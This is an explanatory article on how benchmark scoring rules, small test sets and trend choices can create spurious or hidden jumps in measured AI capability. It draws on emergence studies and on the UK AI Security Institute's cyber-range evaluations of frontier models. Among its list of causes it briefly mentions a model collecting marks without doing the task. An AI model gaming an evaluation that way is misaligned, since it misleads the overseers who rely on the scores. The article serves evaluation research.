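# Spurious jumps in measured AI capability: metric artifacts, benchmark noise and the statistics of a capability trigger

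## What a capability jump is and how it is measured

A capability jump is a gain between AI models that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicts. Researchers infer such gains from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a rule for scoring a model's answers. A jump is spurious when the score rises sharply but what the models can actually do improves at its usual pace or not at all. The difference matters most to those who have promised to act when a jump occurs, namely AI companies that tie their safeguards to measured capability and governments that may one day have to warn one another.

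### One measurement from start to finish

GPQA-Diamond is a small benchmark of 198 items (tasks or questions), each a hard science question with four possible answers. Testing a model on it requires software that adds an instruction to each question, sends it to the model and collects the reply. That software, together with the tools, hardware and limits within which the model works, is called the harness. Harnesses can differ even for a test this simple. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmark results, compared four public implementations and found four different wordings of the instruction. Their default temperatures, which control how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, ranged from 0 to 1.

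A scoring rule then turns each reply into a mark. For GPQA-Diamond, a short program usually searches the reply for the chosen letter and gives one point if it is correct and none otherwise. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming problems, the tester runs a suite of checks on the code the model wrote. Other benchmarks use a second language model as the grader. The score is the average of the marks, normally given as a percentage.

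One benchmark rarely supports a trend for long. Benchmarks tend to reach saturation within one to three years, by Epoch AI's estimate, meaning that the best scores come so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates strong models. Anyone who wants to compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026 therefore has to join several benchmarks together. A capability index does this: it gives each model one number, estimated from its scores on many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 of them, rests on a method from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams. Its central equation is

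expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which is how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the whole table of models and benchmarks, then fixes the units by placing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, at 130 and 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists the detection of rapid accelerations among its uses.

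The last step is to compare the result with a trend. Epoch AI fits a straight line to the index values of frontier models, meaning those that were the best available when they were released. In data of 1 September 2026, that line rises 14 points a year. It has a 90% prediction interval, the range in which the next frontier model should fall nine times in ten if the trend has not changed. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has an index value of 162.5. For that day the line is at 162.0 and the interval runs from 158.9 to 166.9, so the release was ordinary by this index.

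### Ability, score and departure from trend

Depending on the benchmark, a model's score can change a lot when its ability changes modestly, or barely change when its ability changes a lot. Epoch AI gives an example with two equally difficult benchmarks, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles) and WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems). When a model's index value rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The same improvement would look like a leap to someone who followed only ARC-AGI, but not to someone who followed only WeirdML.

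An index reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Ten points near the bottom of the scale equal ten points near the top only because the method assumes that one S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. A different curve would leave the models in nearly the same order but widen some gaps and shrink others. A claim that one model is better than another is therefore fairly safe, but a claim about a capability jump depends on the choice of curve because it is always about the size of a gap.

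Whether a model counts as a jump also depends on the trend it is compared with. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, one of the first reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Its index value is 142.7. Epoch AI's trend line for the older, non-reasoning models stood at about 134.3 that week, and the top of the prediction interval was just above 139. So o1 was outside the interval and some 8 points above the line, which is well over a year's progress at the old pace of 6 points a year. Compared with the line for reasoning models, o1 is less than two points high and well inside the interval.

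Both lines rely on hindsight. The older trend includes models released up to February 2025, two months after o1, and sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning already presumes that the new kind was different. An analyst in December 2024 would have had fewer models to fit and perhaps no second category. The o1 jump may still be real, but "above trend" is an incomplete description without the models that define the trend, the date the data end, and the scale.

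A capability trigger is a rule that specifies which measured change obliges someone to act or to notify others. The rule has to be fixed before the result is known, because if the people responsible choose the benchmark or the comparison line after seeing the score, they can reach nearly any verdict they like.

### The four outcomes of a trigger

Either ability jumped or it did not, and either the trigger fired or it did not. That gives four cases.

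| | Trigger fires | Trigger does not fire |
|---|---|---|
| Ability jumped | Real jump seen | Missed jump |
| Ability did not jump | False alarm | No jump, no alarm |

The people who run the trigger know whether it fired (the column), but they may not find out for months, if ever, whether capability really jumped (the row).

A false alarm might lead a company to restrict or delay a model that is no more dangerous than the last one. If the alarm goes to a foreign government, that government is also less likely to believe the sender's next warning. If a company misses a jump, it releases the model with safeguards designed for a weaker one. Lowering the threshold for an alarm reduces missed jumps but increases false alarms, and only better measurement can reduce both at once.

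A model may improve sharply and also have seen some of the test answers in training. The trigger then fires correctly, but the jump size reported in the notification is wrong because part of the score comes from having seen the answers.

### Standard error, confidence interval and power

Suppose a gambler tosses a coin 100 times, gets 57 heads and wonders whether the coin is biased. If she repeated the 100 tosses many times, the share of heads would vary. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a share of heads p in n tosses, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 5 percentage points here. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, which gives a range of about 47% to 67%. Intervals calculated this way contain the coin's true rate of heads about 95 times in 100. This one includes 50%, so she cannot rule out a fair coin.

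Suppose she calls a coin bent if it gives more than 60 or fewer than 40 heads in 100 throws. She will wrongly call a fair coin bent 3–4% of the time, which is her false-alarm rate. That rate is low, but her rule will detect a coin that lands heads 60% of the time in only about 46% of attempts. This is the test's power, the probability that it detects a real effect of a stated size. More throws would increase it. With 1,000 throws, she can set the limits at 469 and 531, keep roughly the same false-alarm rate, and almost never miss the 60% coin.

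Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this reasoning to benchmarks. He treats the items as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. The score on those items is only an estimate of how the model would do on the whole pool, which is what matters. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a plain-language companion to the paper, describes this as separating the underlying skill from the "luck of the draw". For a model that scores 77% on the 198 items of GPQA-Diamond, the coin formula gives a standard error of 3 points and an interval from about 71% to 83%. Epoch AI saw similar variation when it ran one model, gpt-oss, with different instructions and temperatures. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that was not statistically significant on so few questions.

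Miller estimates that a test needs about 969 items to detect a 3-point difference between two models 80% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. This estimate relies on assumptions that he calls fictional but reasonable, and it supposes no randomness in the models' answers. When answers do vary and each model tries each item once, he puts the smallest difference that a 198-item benchmark can reliably detect at 13.2 points. With ten attempts per item, it falls to 7.5 points.

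Treating benchmark questions as independent coin tosses can understate or overstate the uncertainty in a result. Several questions often concern the same passage of text, and then 100 questions carry less information than 100 independent tosses. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that the usual formula is fine for thousands of items but gives inadequate estimates of uncertainty for small, specialised benchmarks. This is a problem for capability triggers, since tests of dangerous skills are often small. When two models take the same test, they face the same easy and hard questions, so comparing them item by item as well as by total score removes much of the luck in the choice of questions without extra testing.

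Only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran a statistical test of any kind, according to a count cited in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, says that testers often treat a language model as if it gave the same output every time, although its output varies.

Better statistics would not remove every error from a score, because a confidence interval accounts only for chance. A model that memorised the answers will get a high score with a narrow interval.

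### Who has to act on a jump

Developers already attach obligations to measured capability. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026, as "a significant jump in cyber capabilities" that meets the Critical threshold of its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules on which capabilities call for which safeguards. A jump is a departure from trend that can happen far below any threshold, and a model can also reach a threshold through steady progress, without a jump. A rule about thresholds needs one good measurement, while a rule about jumps also needs a good forecast and an estimate of the forecast's typical error.

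Governments have not got that far. On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Washington had proposed a system for the United States and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* noted that he did not explain how it would work. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the channel to deal with events, such as an autonomous AI agent breaking into a computer system in either country. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*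 reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

There is no public promise to warn about sudden advances themselves, and the information needed for a warning might not reach a government. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary for Project Syndicate, point out that no US federal law or regulation specifically requires AI companies to report dangerous capabilities. An incident leaves a victim or a log file that both sides can examine, whereas the evidence for a capability jump is a number. The other government will want to know how that number was produced before it believes the warning or acts on it.

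It would have good reason to ask, because a score can leave its trend with no matching change in ability in several ways:

- The scoring rule gives credit only for a complete and exact answer, so gradual progress on the parts shows up as a sudden rise at the end. The dispute over "emergent" abilities in language models is largely about this.
- The model was lucky, either in the items or in the run that somebody chose to publish.
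- The tester changed the harness, for instance by allowing more time or better tools.
- The benchmark suffers from contamination, which means that its items or answers were in the model's training data or within its reach during the test. Or the model found a way to collect the marks without doing the task.
- The items are too easy, too hard or simply faulty.
- The trend is wrong, because an analyst fitted it to a handful of models or decided after the fact where it bends.

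## How all-or-nothing scoring turns smooth progress into a jump

Developers make language models stronger partly by making them bigger. During training, a model predicts the next token of a text, which is a word or a piece of one. The less probability it gave to the token that actually followed, the higher its loss. Loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, a pattern that researchers call a scaling law and use for forecasts. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which scores on particular tasks did not improve smoothly as models grew.

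### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. On a plot of score against model size, the score stays at the level of guessing up to some critical size and then climbs well above that level. Short arithmetic problems are the best-known case. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero below 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), as did Google's LaMDA models below 68 billion. On MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better.

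Extrapolation failed badly in one of Wei and colleagues' examples. GPT-3 scored no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meanings, even at its full size of 175 billion parameters. Its developers suspected the model's design or its training objective, and suggested a different kind of model. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design and 540 billion parameters, and it scored above chance. Wei and colleagues warned that risks could emerge in the same way as abilities. That would be the worst case for a capability trigger, because the scores of smaller models would contain no warning.

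They also suggested that scoring might help explain their own examples. If a long answer earns a point only when every part of it matches, small gains that compound could look like emergence. To check, they compared LaMDA's loss with its score on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks built by many researchers. On all six, the loss improved even among the small models whose scores were no better than chance. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, since jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks and under some scores that give partial credit.

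### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

A year later Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, turned the doubt into a derivation. They suppose that loss falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss(N) = (N/c)^α, with c > 0 and α < 0

When only one token is correct, the loss on it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. Undoing the logarithm gives the chance of getting one token right:

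p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

This chance rises smoothly towards 1 as the model grows. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and earns a point only if all of them are right. If the tokens succeed or fail independently, their chances multiply:

accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

Token edit distance scores the same answers by counting the tokens one would have to change, add or delete to make each answer correct. Its expected value is about L(1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, the two measures compare as follows.

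| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens out of five | Chance that all five are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

Each row has half an error fewer than the one before, but the exact-match score rises by about 5 points, then 9, 16 and 26. Someone who saw only the last column would think progress was speeding up.

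The table doesn't include model sizes. As a rough illustration, if α is −0.5, the loss halves each time model size quadruples. A model family that starts with a loss of 1 then gets 0.7% of five-token answers right, and four successive quadruplings raise that to 8%, 29%, 54% and 73%, with no special size along the way.

When model size is on a logarithmic axis, a longer answer moves this curve to the right without changing its shape, because multiplying the loss by L has the same effect as using a larger c. With α at −0.5, a model needs 25 times as many parameters to do as well on a five-token answer as on a single token. The longer answer adds the long stretch near zero before the rise. Tasks that differ only in length will therefore "emerge" at different sizes within one steadily improving family. GPT-3 fits this pattern. In the figures that Wei and colleagues list, three-digit sums appeared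 at 13 billion parameters, and four- and five-digit sums at 175 billion.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. When a model adds two numbers, for example, one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. When errors cluster like this, the chance of a fully correct answer is higher than p^L, and the bend is gentler than in the table. Schaeffer and colleagues defend the approximation by pointing out that its curves still look like the published ones.

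### Zeros that are not zero

A test with few items makes the effect worse, because a model with very low accuracy will often score zero. A model that gets 0.1% of answers right will score zero on a 100-item test about 90% of the time (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). For a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer, the tester needs about 3,000 items. On the 100-item test, a rise in accuracy from 0.01% to 0.1% to 1% could easily show up as 0, 0 and 1 correct answers, although the model is ten times as accurate at each step.

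Gaps in size between the available models also make smooth progress look like a jump. When Schaeffer and colleagues did their work, OpenAI let outsiders query four sizes of GPT-3, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is 26 times the size of the next. In the example above, a 26-fold increase can raise the score from 8% to 61%, and an analyst with no model in between will see a single jump.

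### Testing the explanation

If the derivation is right, scoring the same answers with a different metric should remove the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from four GPT-3 models to two kinds of problem, the product of two 2-digit numbers and the sum of two 4-digit numbers. Exact-match scores rose abruptly with model size when the answer had four or five digits, but the same answers improved smoothly when scored by token edit distance. When the researchers returned to exact match with more test problems, all four models scored above chance, including those that had seemed unable to do the task. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, consistent with p^L.

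Other developers had not opened their models to outside queries, so for those Schaeffer and colleagues analysed the published BIG-Bench results. They used an emergence score, which the creators of BIG-Bench had devised to pick out sudden rises along a series of models ordered by size:

emergence score = ± (highest result − lowest result) / √(median squared change between neighbouring models)

The sign is positive if the highest result comes from a larger model than the lowest. A model family that gains 10 points at each of four size increases has a score of 4. A family with results of 1, 2, 4, 3 and 40 has a score of about 25, because its typical change is small compared with its total rise.

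The length of the answer also affects the emergence score. For the five models in the table above, the score is 4 if we measure the expected number of correct tokens, 4.3 if a point requires five correct tokens in a row, and 16 if it requires twenty.

At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. A high emergence score only suggests emergence, so Schaeffer and colleagues also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, had marked by hand. More than 92% of those abilities appeared under either Exact String Match, the rule in the derivation, or Multiple Choice Grade, which gives a point if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option.

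Multiple Choice Grade produces a jump in a different way, because it applies a threshold. Suppose a question has two options and successive models assign probabilities of 40%, 45%, 49%, 51% and 55% to the correct one. The grades are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the squared gap between 1 and the probability on the correct option, is 0.36, 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 (lower is better). A whole benchmark jumps only if many of its questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. On the BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA had jumped under Multiple Choice Grade, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

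Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt gains. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and rebuild it, and the rebuilding error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the pictures whose error was below a suitable cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Networks that read handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they earned a point only for getting every character in a sequence right.

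The image experiments prove that a scoring rule can create a jump on its own, but not that it created any particular published jump. The GPT-3 result is stronger evidence because it covers one of the original claims and keeps the answers fixed, though it includes just two arithmetic tasks and four models. The 92% figure is harder to interpret, because if most BIG-Bench results came from those two metrics, most claimed jumps would too, whatever their cause. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways and that the other ways show no emergence.

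They also partly answer the point about partial credit, because a score that gives partial credit can still change steeply. BLEU and ROUGE, two of the partial-credit scores that Wei and colleagues used, measure the overlap between an answer and a reference text. In simulations, both dropped sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. BLEU can even give zero to a three-word answer identical to the reference, because it multiplies the match rates for sequences of one to four words and a three-word answer has no four-word sequence. Edit distance can also be a poor measure of numerical error, since turning 999 into 1000 takes four single-digit edits even though the numbers differ by only one.

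Some jumps may be due to chance. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, and that we should expect a few sudden rises among so many combinations. Their round numbers multiply to 88,000, not the million or so they give, but the argument works with either figure.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* concludes only that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages, and says that it doesn't rule out real ones. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The experiments don't support that, because the smooth measures were found for abilities that had already appeared, and choosing the right measure beforehand is harder. Tianshi Li,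 a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, saying that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In the same article, Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps remain when the metric changes, and Jason Wei argued that in arithmetic only the right answer matters.

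Wei's point also applies to dangerous skills. An attacker who gets halfway through a network and stops has not taken it over. If harm comes only with complete success, an all-or-nothing score tracks the harm better than partial credit does, and a sudden rise in it is worrying even when the underlying skill grew at its usual pace. A trigger meant to detect a break in the trend of ability has to separate a jump in the score from a jump in the skill.

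### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has a test with this structure. The test, called The Last Ones, is a cyber range, a simulated network on which a model can carry out an entire attack. According to The Decoder, the network has about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with no credentials and has to steal some, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

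In April 2026 AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, was the first to complete the range, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, finished in none of its 10. Measured by completed attempts, a capability went from absent to present. The averages are closer, at 22 steps for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6. The blog analysis *How good is Mythos?* points out that Opus 4.6 had come close, reaching step 28 in its best attempt.

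The attack resembles a 32-token answer, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that a model has a constant chance q of succeeding at each step and that the attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of finishing is then q^32, and the expected number of completed steps is

q + q² + … + q^32 = q(1 − q^32)/(1 − q)

Choosing q to match each model's average gives the implied finishing rates.

| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
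|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | 16 | 22 |
| Attempts finished | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Implied chance of success per step | 95.3% | 97.6% |
| Implied finishing rate | 21% | 46% |
| Chance of finishing this few or fewer | 9% | 25% |

Under this model, Opus 4.6 could already finish about one attempt in five, so finishing none was somewhat unlucky. Another ten attempts would have given it a 91% chance of at least one success. Which AI model is "first to finish" therefore depends partly on how many attempts the tester runs.

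The success rate per step also rose only slightly, from 95.3% to 97.6%. That halves the failure rate per step, which is enough to double the finishing rate over 32 steps. Results from this range can't show whether halving the failure rate was faster than the trend, because most of the older results used fewer attempts or fewer tokens. *How good is Mythos?* therefore found no usable trend in the best attempts, and only a handful of points for the average number of steps.

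Even without the step model, 3 of 10 against 0 of 10 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is more likely to finish than Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally likely to finish, the three successes could equally well have been any three of the twenty attempts. All three belong to Mythos Preview in 120 of the 1,140 possible combinations, so a result this favourable to it would occur 10.5% of the time by chance, or 21% counting the equally lopsided result in favour of Opus 4.6. If the true finishing rates were 21% and 46%, AISI would have needed roughly 55 attempts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

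Ten attempts per model are too few to distinguish the two models reliably, even when they are compared by average steps completed. Under the constant-chance model, the number of steps has a standard deviation of about 11 for both AI models. The standard error is therefore 3.6 steps for an average over ten attempts and 5.1 steps for the difference between two such averages, so the observed gap of six steps is only 1.2 standard errors. The average is still the better measure for following progress over time, and *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses it for this range. However, when a later version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's second range, Epoch AI had to leave the result out because AISI had given no average.

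More attempts or a larger difference can make luck an unlikely explanation. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the later version had finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Opus 4.6 had finished it in 0 of 10, and luck alone would produce that split about 0.5% of the time. A trigger that had tested only the first version would have missed this improvement, and AISI notes that a notable jump can happen without a new model release.

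The difference between models was clearer on a harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) describes this range as a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra finished the range in all 12 of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished it. Even if Sol had tried only three times, a result of 12 of 12 against 0 of 3 would occur by chance once in 455 cases. A configuration error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, which makes it harder to say how they would perform against a real network.

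A jump that isn't due to luck can still come from the scoring. On a task that requires 32 successful steps in a row, a model that fails 10% of steps will finish 3% of its attempts, and one that fails 1% will finish 72%. That tenfold drop in the failure rate is a large improvement, but it could have taken several model generations, and a test that records only completions would show most of it at the end.

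### What the constant-chance model leaves out

After a mistake, the models in AISI's tests can keep trying until they have used up their budget of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI found that they complete more steps when they have more tokens, so the 95.3% and 97.6% figures depend on the budget as well as the model. Doubling the budget would probably raise both figures without any change in either model.

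The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard, and when they aren't, the average number of steps completed is a much weaker guide to the finishing rate. On a 32-step task, a model that always completes exactly 16 steps never finishes, but it has the same average as a model that finishes half its attempts and fails at the first step in the other half.

AISI's figures suggest that the early steps are easier than the later ones. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, which leaves an average of about 18 for the seven attempts that failed. Opus 4.6's ten failed attempts averaged 16. If every step were equally hard, failed attempts would have averaged only about 13 steps for Mythos Preview and 12 for Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence because there were so few attempts. But if the early steps are easier, the true finishing rate of Opus 4.6 was probably below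 21%, which makes its 0 of 10 less surprising.

It would also allow for a real jump. If Opus 4.6 kept getting stuck at one or two hard steps late in the attack and Mythos Preview could sometimes get past them, that would be an abrupt gain in a particular skill, and averages of 16 and 22 would mostly hide it. A list of the step at which each attempt stopped would largely settle whether this happened.

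## Real discontinuities and how smooth measures hide them

The metric explanation of emergence assumes that a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly as the model grows. Schaeffer and colleagues based this assumption on scaling laws. But a scaling law describes loss averaged over a large body of text, and an average can fall smoothly while some of its parts change suddenly. If the chance of success at one skill jumps, the exact-match score jumps too, and the scoring rule isn't the cause.

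### A bend that survives a change of metric

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for such changes by training more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and testing them on twelve benchmarks. They plotted the scores against each model's loss on its training text instead of its size, because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach a lower loss than a large model trained on little. Models of different sizes fell on nearly the same curve.

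On eight of the benchmarks, scores rose from the start. On the other four, scores stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. A loss of 2.2 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. Two of the four, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese, are exams with four options per question. The other two are GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and its Chinese translation.

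Multiple-choice accuracy has a cutoff built in, so Du and colleagues rescored the two exams with two continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the correct option and the Brier score. On both measures, models began to beat guessing at about the same loss as they did on accuracy.

The Brier score was already improving before that point, but this may not support the metric explanation, because a model can bring its score down from 1.5 to 0.75 just by learning to hedge. With four options, the score adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the rest. Without reading the question, a model that always puts 100% on option A gets 1.5 on average, and a model that always gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Du and colleagues therefore count progress from 0.75 downwards.

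Du and colleagues suspect that the same thing happened with LaMDA, whose jumps had disappeared under the Brier score. If Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks they plotted, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth curve would then mostly show small models getting better at guessing. But Du and colleagues only inferred this division from how low the published scores were.

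### What remains of the metric explanation

Du and colleagues' results show that a continuous metric doesn't always remove emergence. Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that the curve bends rather than jumps, because scores climb gradually once the loss falls below 2.2. The ability is still unpredictable in the sense that an analyst who extrapolated the flat part of the curve would miss the rise.

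They could also point out that the continuous check covers only the two exams. Du and colleagues scored the maths problems by exact match, which requires every part of a long answer to be right, so gradual improvement could explain the flat stretch there. For the exams, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sudden gains on MMLU to models learning the multiple-choice format. If that also happened at a loss of 2.2, the models did change abruptly, but in how they answered, and their knowledge may have built up gradually beforehand.

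A shortage of test items is a less plausible explanation for the flat stretch here than it was for GPT-3's arithmetic. Du and colleagues used 14,042 MMLU questions, which gives a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points for a model that guesses. Slow progress could go undetected in the flat stretch only if it added up to less than about one point. On C-Eval, with 1,346 questions, about two points of progress could go undetected.

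*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), also criticizes the cutoff used in the BIG-Bench analysis. According to the survey, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a result as emergent only if its emergence score was above 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump. The objection is fair but doesn't overturn the result, because Jason Wei's hand-marked list didn't use the cutoff and also had emergence under only 4 of the 39 metrics.

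The survey also objects that Schaeffer and colleagues made the GPT-3 results look smooth by switching to a logarithmic axis, on which a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% looks like one more even step. This does not count against the metric explanation, which predicts a steep rise in accuracy. Schaeffer and colleagues used the logarithmic axis to show that the small models' accuracy was above chance.

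### Abrupt learning inside a training run

For years, researchers have seen sudden changes in models during training. In 2022 Power and colleagues described grokking in small networks trained on modular arithmetic. The networks first memorised the training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones, and much later they switched to near-perfect answers on the new ones too. In the same year Olsson and colleagues linked in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from the prompt, to induction heads. An attention head is a component that selects which earlier tokens the model uses for its next prediction. An induction head is an attention head that finds the previous occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. Models acquire induction heads within a short stretch of training.

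The best recent evidence comes from Pythia, a set of open models with saved copies from throughout training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. In one task, the model reads the digits 1 to 9 and then 1 to 8, and has to predict 9. The probability a model gave to the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies. For most of the 143,000-step training run, saved copies are 1,000 steps apart.

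Baherwani and colleagues also identified what had changed. When they put the attention patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump into the copy of the model saved just before it, they recovered most of the gain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) argues that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes of metric, prompt and data subset and if there is a mechanism behind it. The Pythia result does well on metric and mechanism but is weaker on prompts. Its main analysis uses only one prompt per task, because the timing of the jump varies slightly between prompts.

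Berti and colleagues describe a similar result for factual knowledge. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text and found sharp transitions in how much of the biographies the models learned, as the models grew and as the share of biographies rose. The transitions appeared in loss on unseen text, a continuous measure. Below a critical share, the models learned almost none of the facts, even when each had appeared thousands of times.

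Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, report a change in a 3.6-million-parameter model that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change of state, such as water boiling. At one point in training, the model's output went from fragments to proper words. The change was visible in the length and variety of the words but not in the loss. This is weaker evidence because counting correctly spelled words is all-or-nothing scoring. One wrong character spoils a word, so smooth progress on characters would produce a fairly sudden rise in correct words.

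### Training runs that split into two groups

Developers usually train one model of each size, so a plot of their results can't separate the effect of size from the effect of luck. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models of each size to add long numbers. Runs of the same size differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones.

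At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that could do the task and a group that mostly could not. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy and the average accuracy of those runs mostly rose gradually. The smallest models always failed. Successful runs first appeared, quite suddenly, once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer, well before most runs succeeded.

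To rule out a scoring artifact, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, and still found the two groups. They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. They reset the last attention layer and the output layer of the 500-million-parameter version, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times with different seeds. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, one group of models scored close to 0% because they didn't answer in the required format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter version scored at or above chance in every run.

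The split is evidence against both sides of the older debate. It remained under a continuous metric, and there is no single critical size, since the size at which a skill appears varies from run to run. Zhao and colleagues conclude that forecasters should estimate both the probability that a run acquires the skill and how well it performs if it does.

We don't know how far this applies to frontier models, because nobody trains one 80 times. In Baherwani and colleagues' experiment, luck mattered less in larger models. Some of the smallest Pythia models never learned the digit task, but all ten runs at 160 million parameters learned it, as did all ten at 410 million. If that holds generally, luck matters most for skills that are only just within a model's reach, which are the skills a capability trigger is supposed to catch.

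Sun and Wang (2025) found no sharp transitions in scores from a public leaderboard, which covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. All twelve curves of score against model size were continuous, though some had dips. The analysis covers far more models than any of the studies above, but it fits smooth curves to a pool of models with different training data. If each model family acquired a skill abruptly at a different size, the fitted curve would still show a gradual rise.

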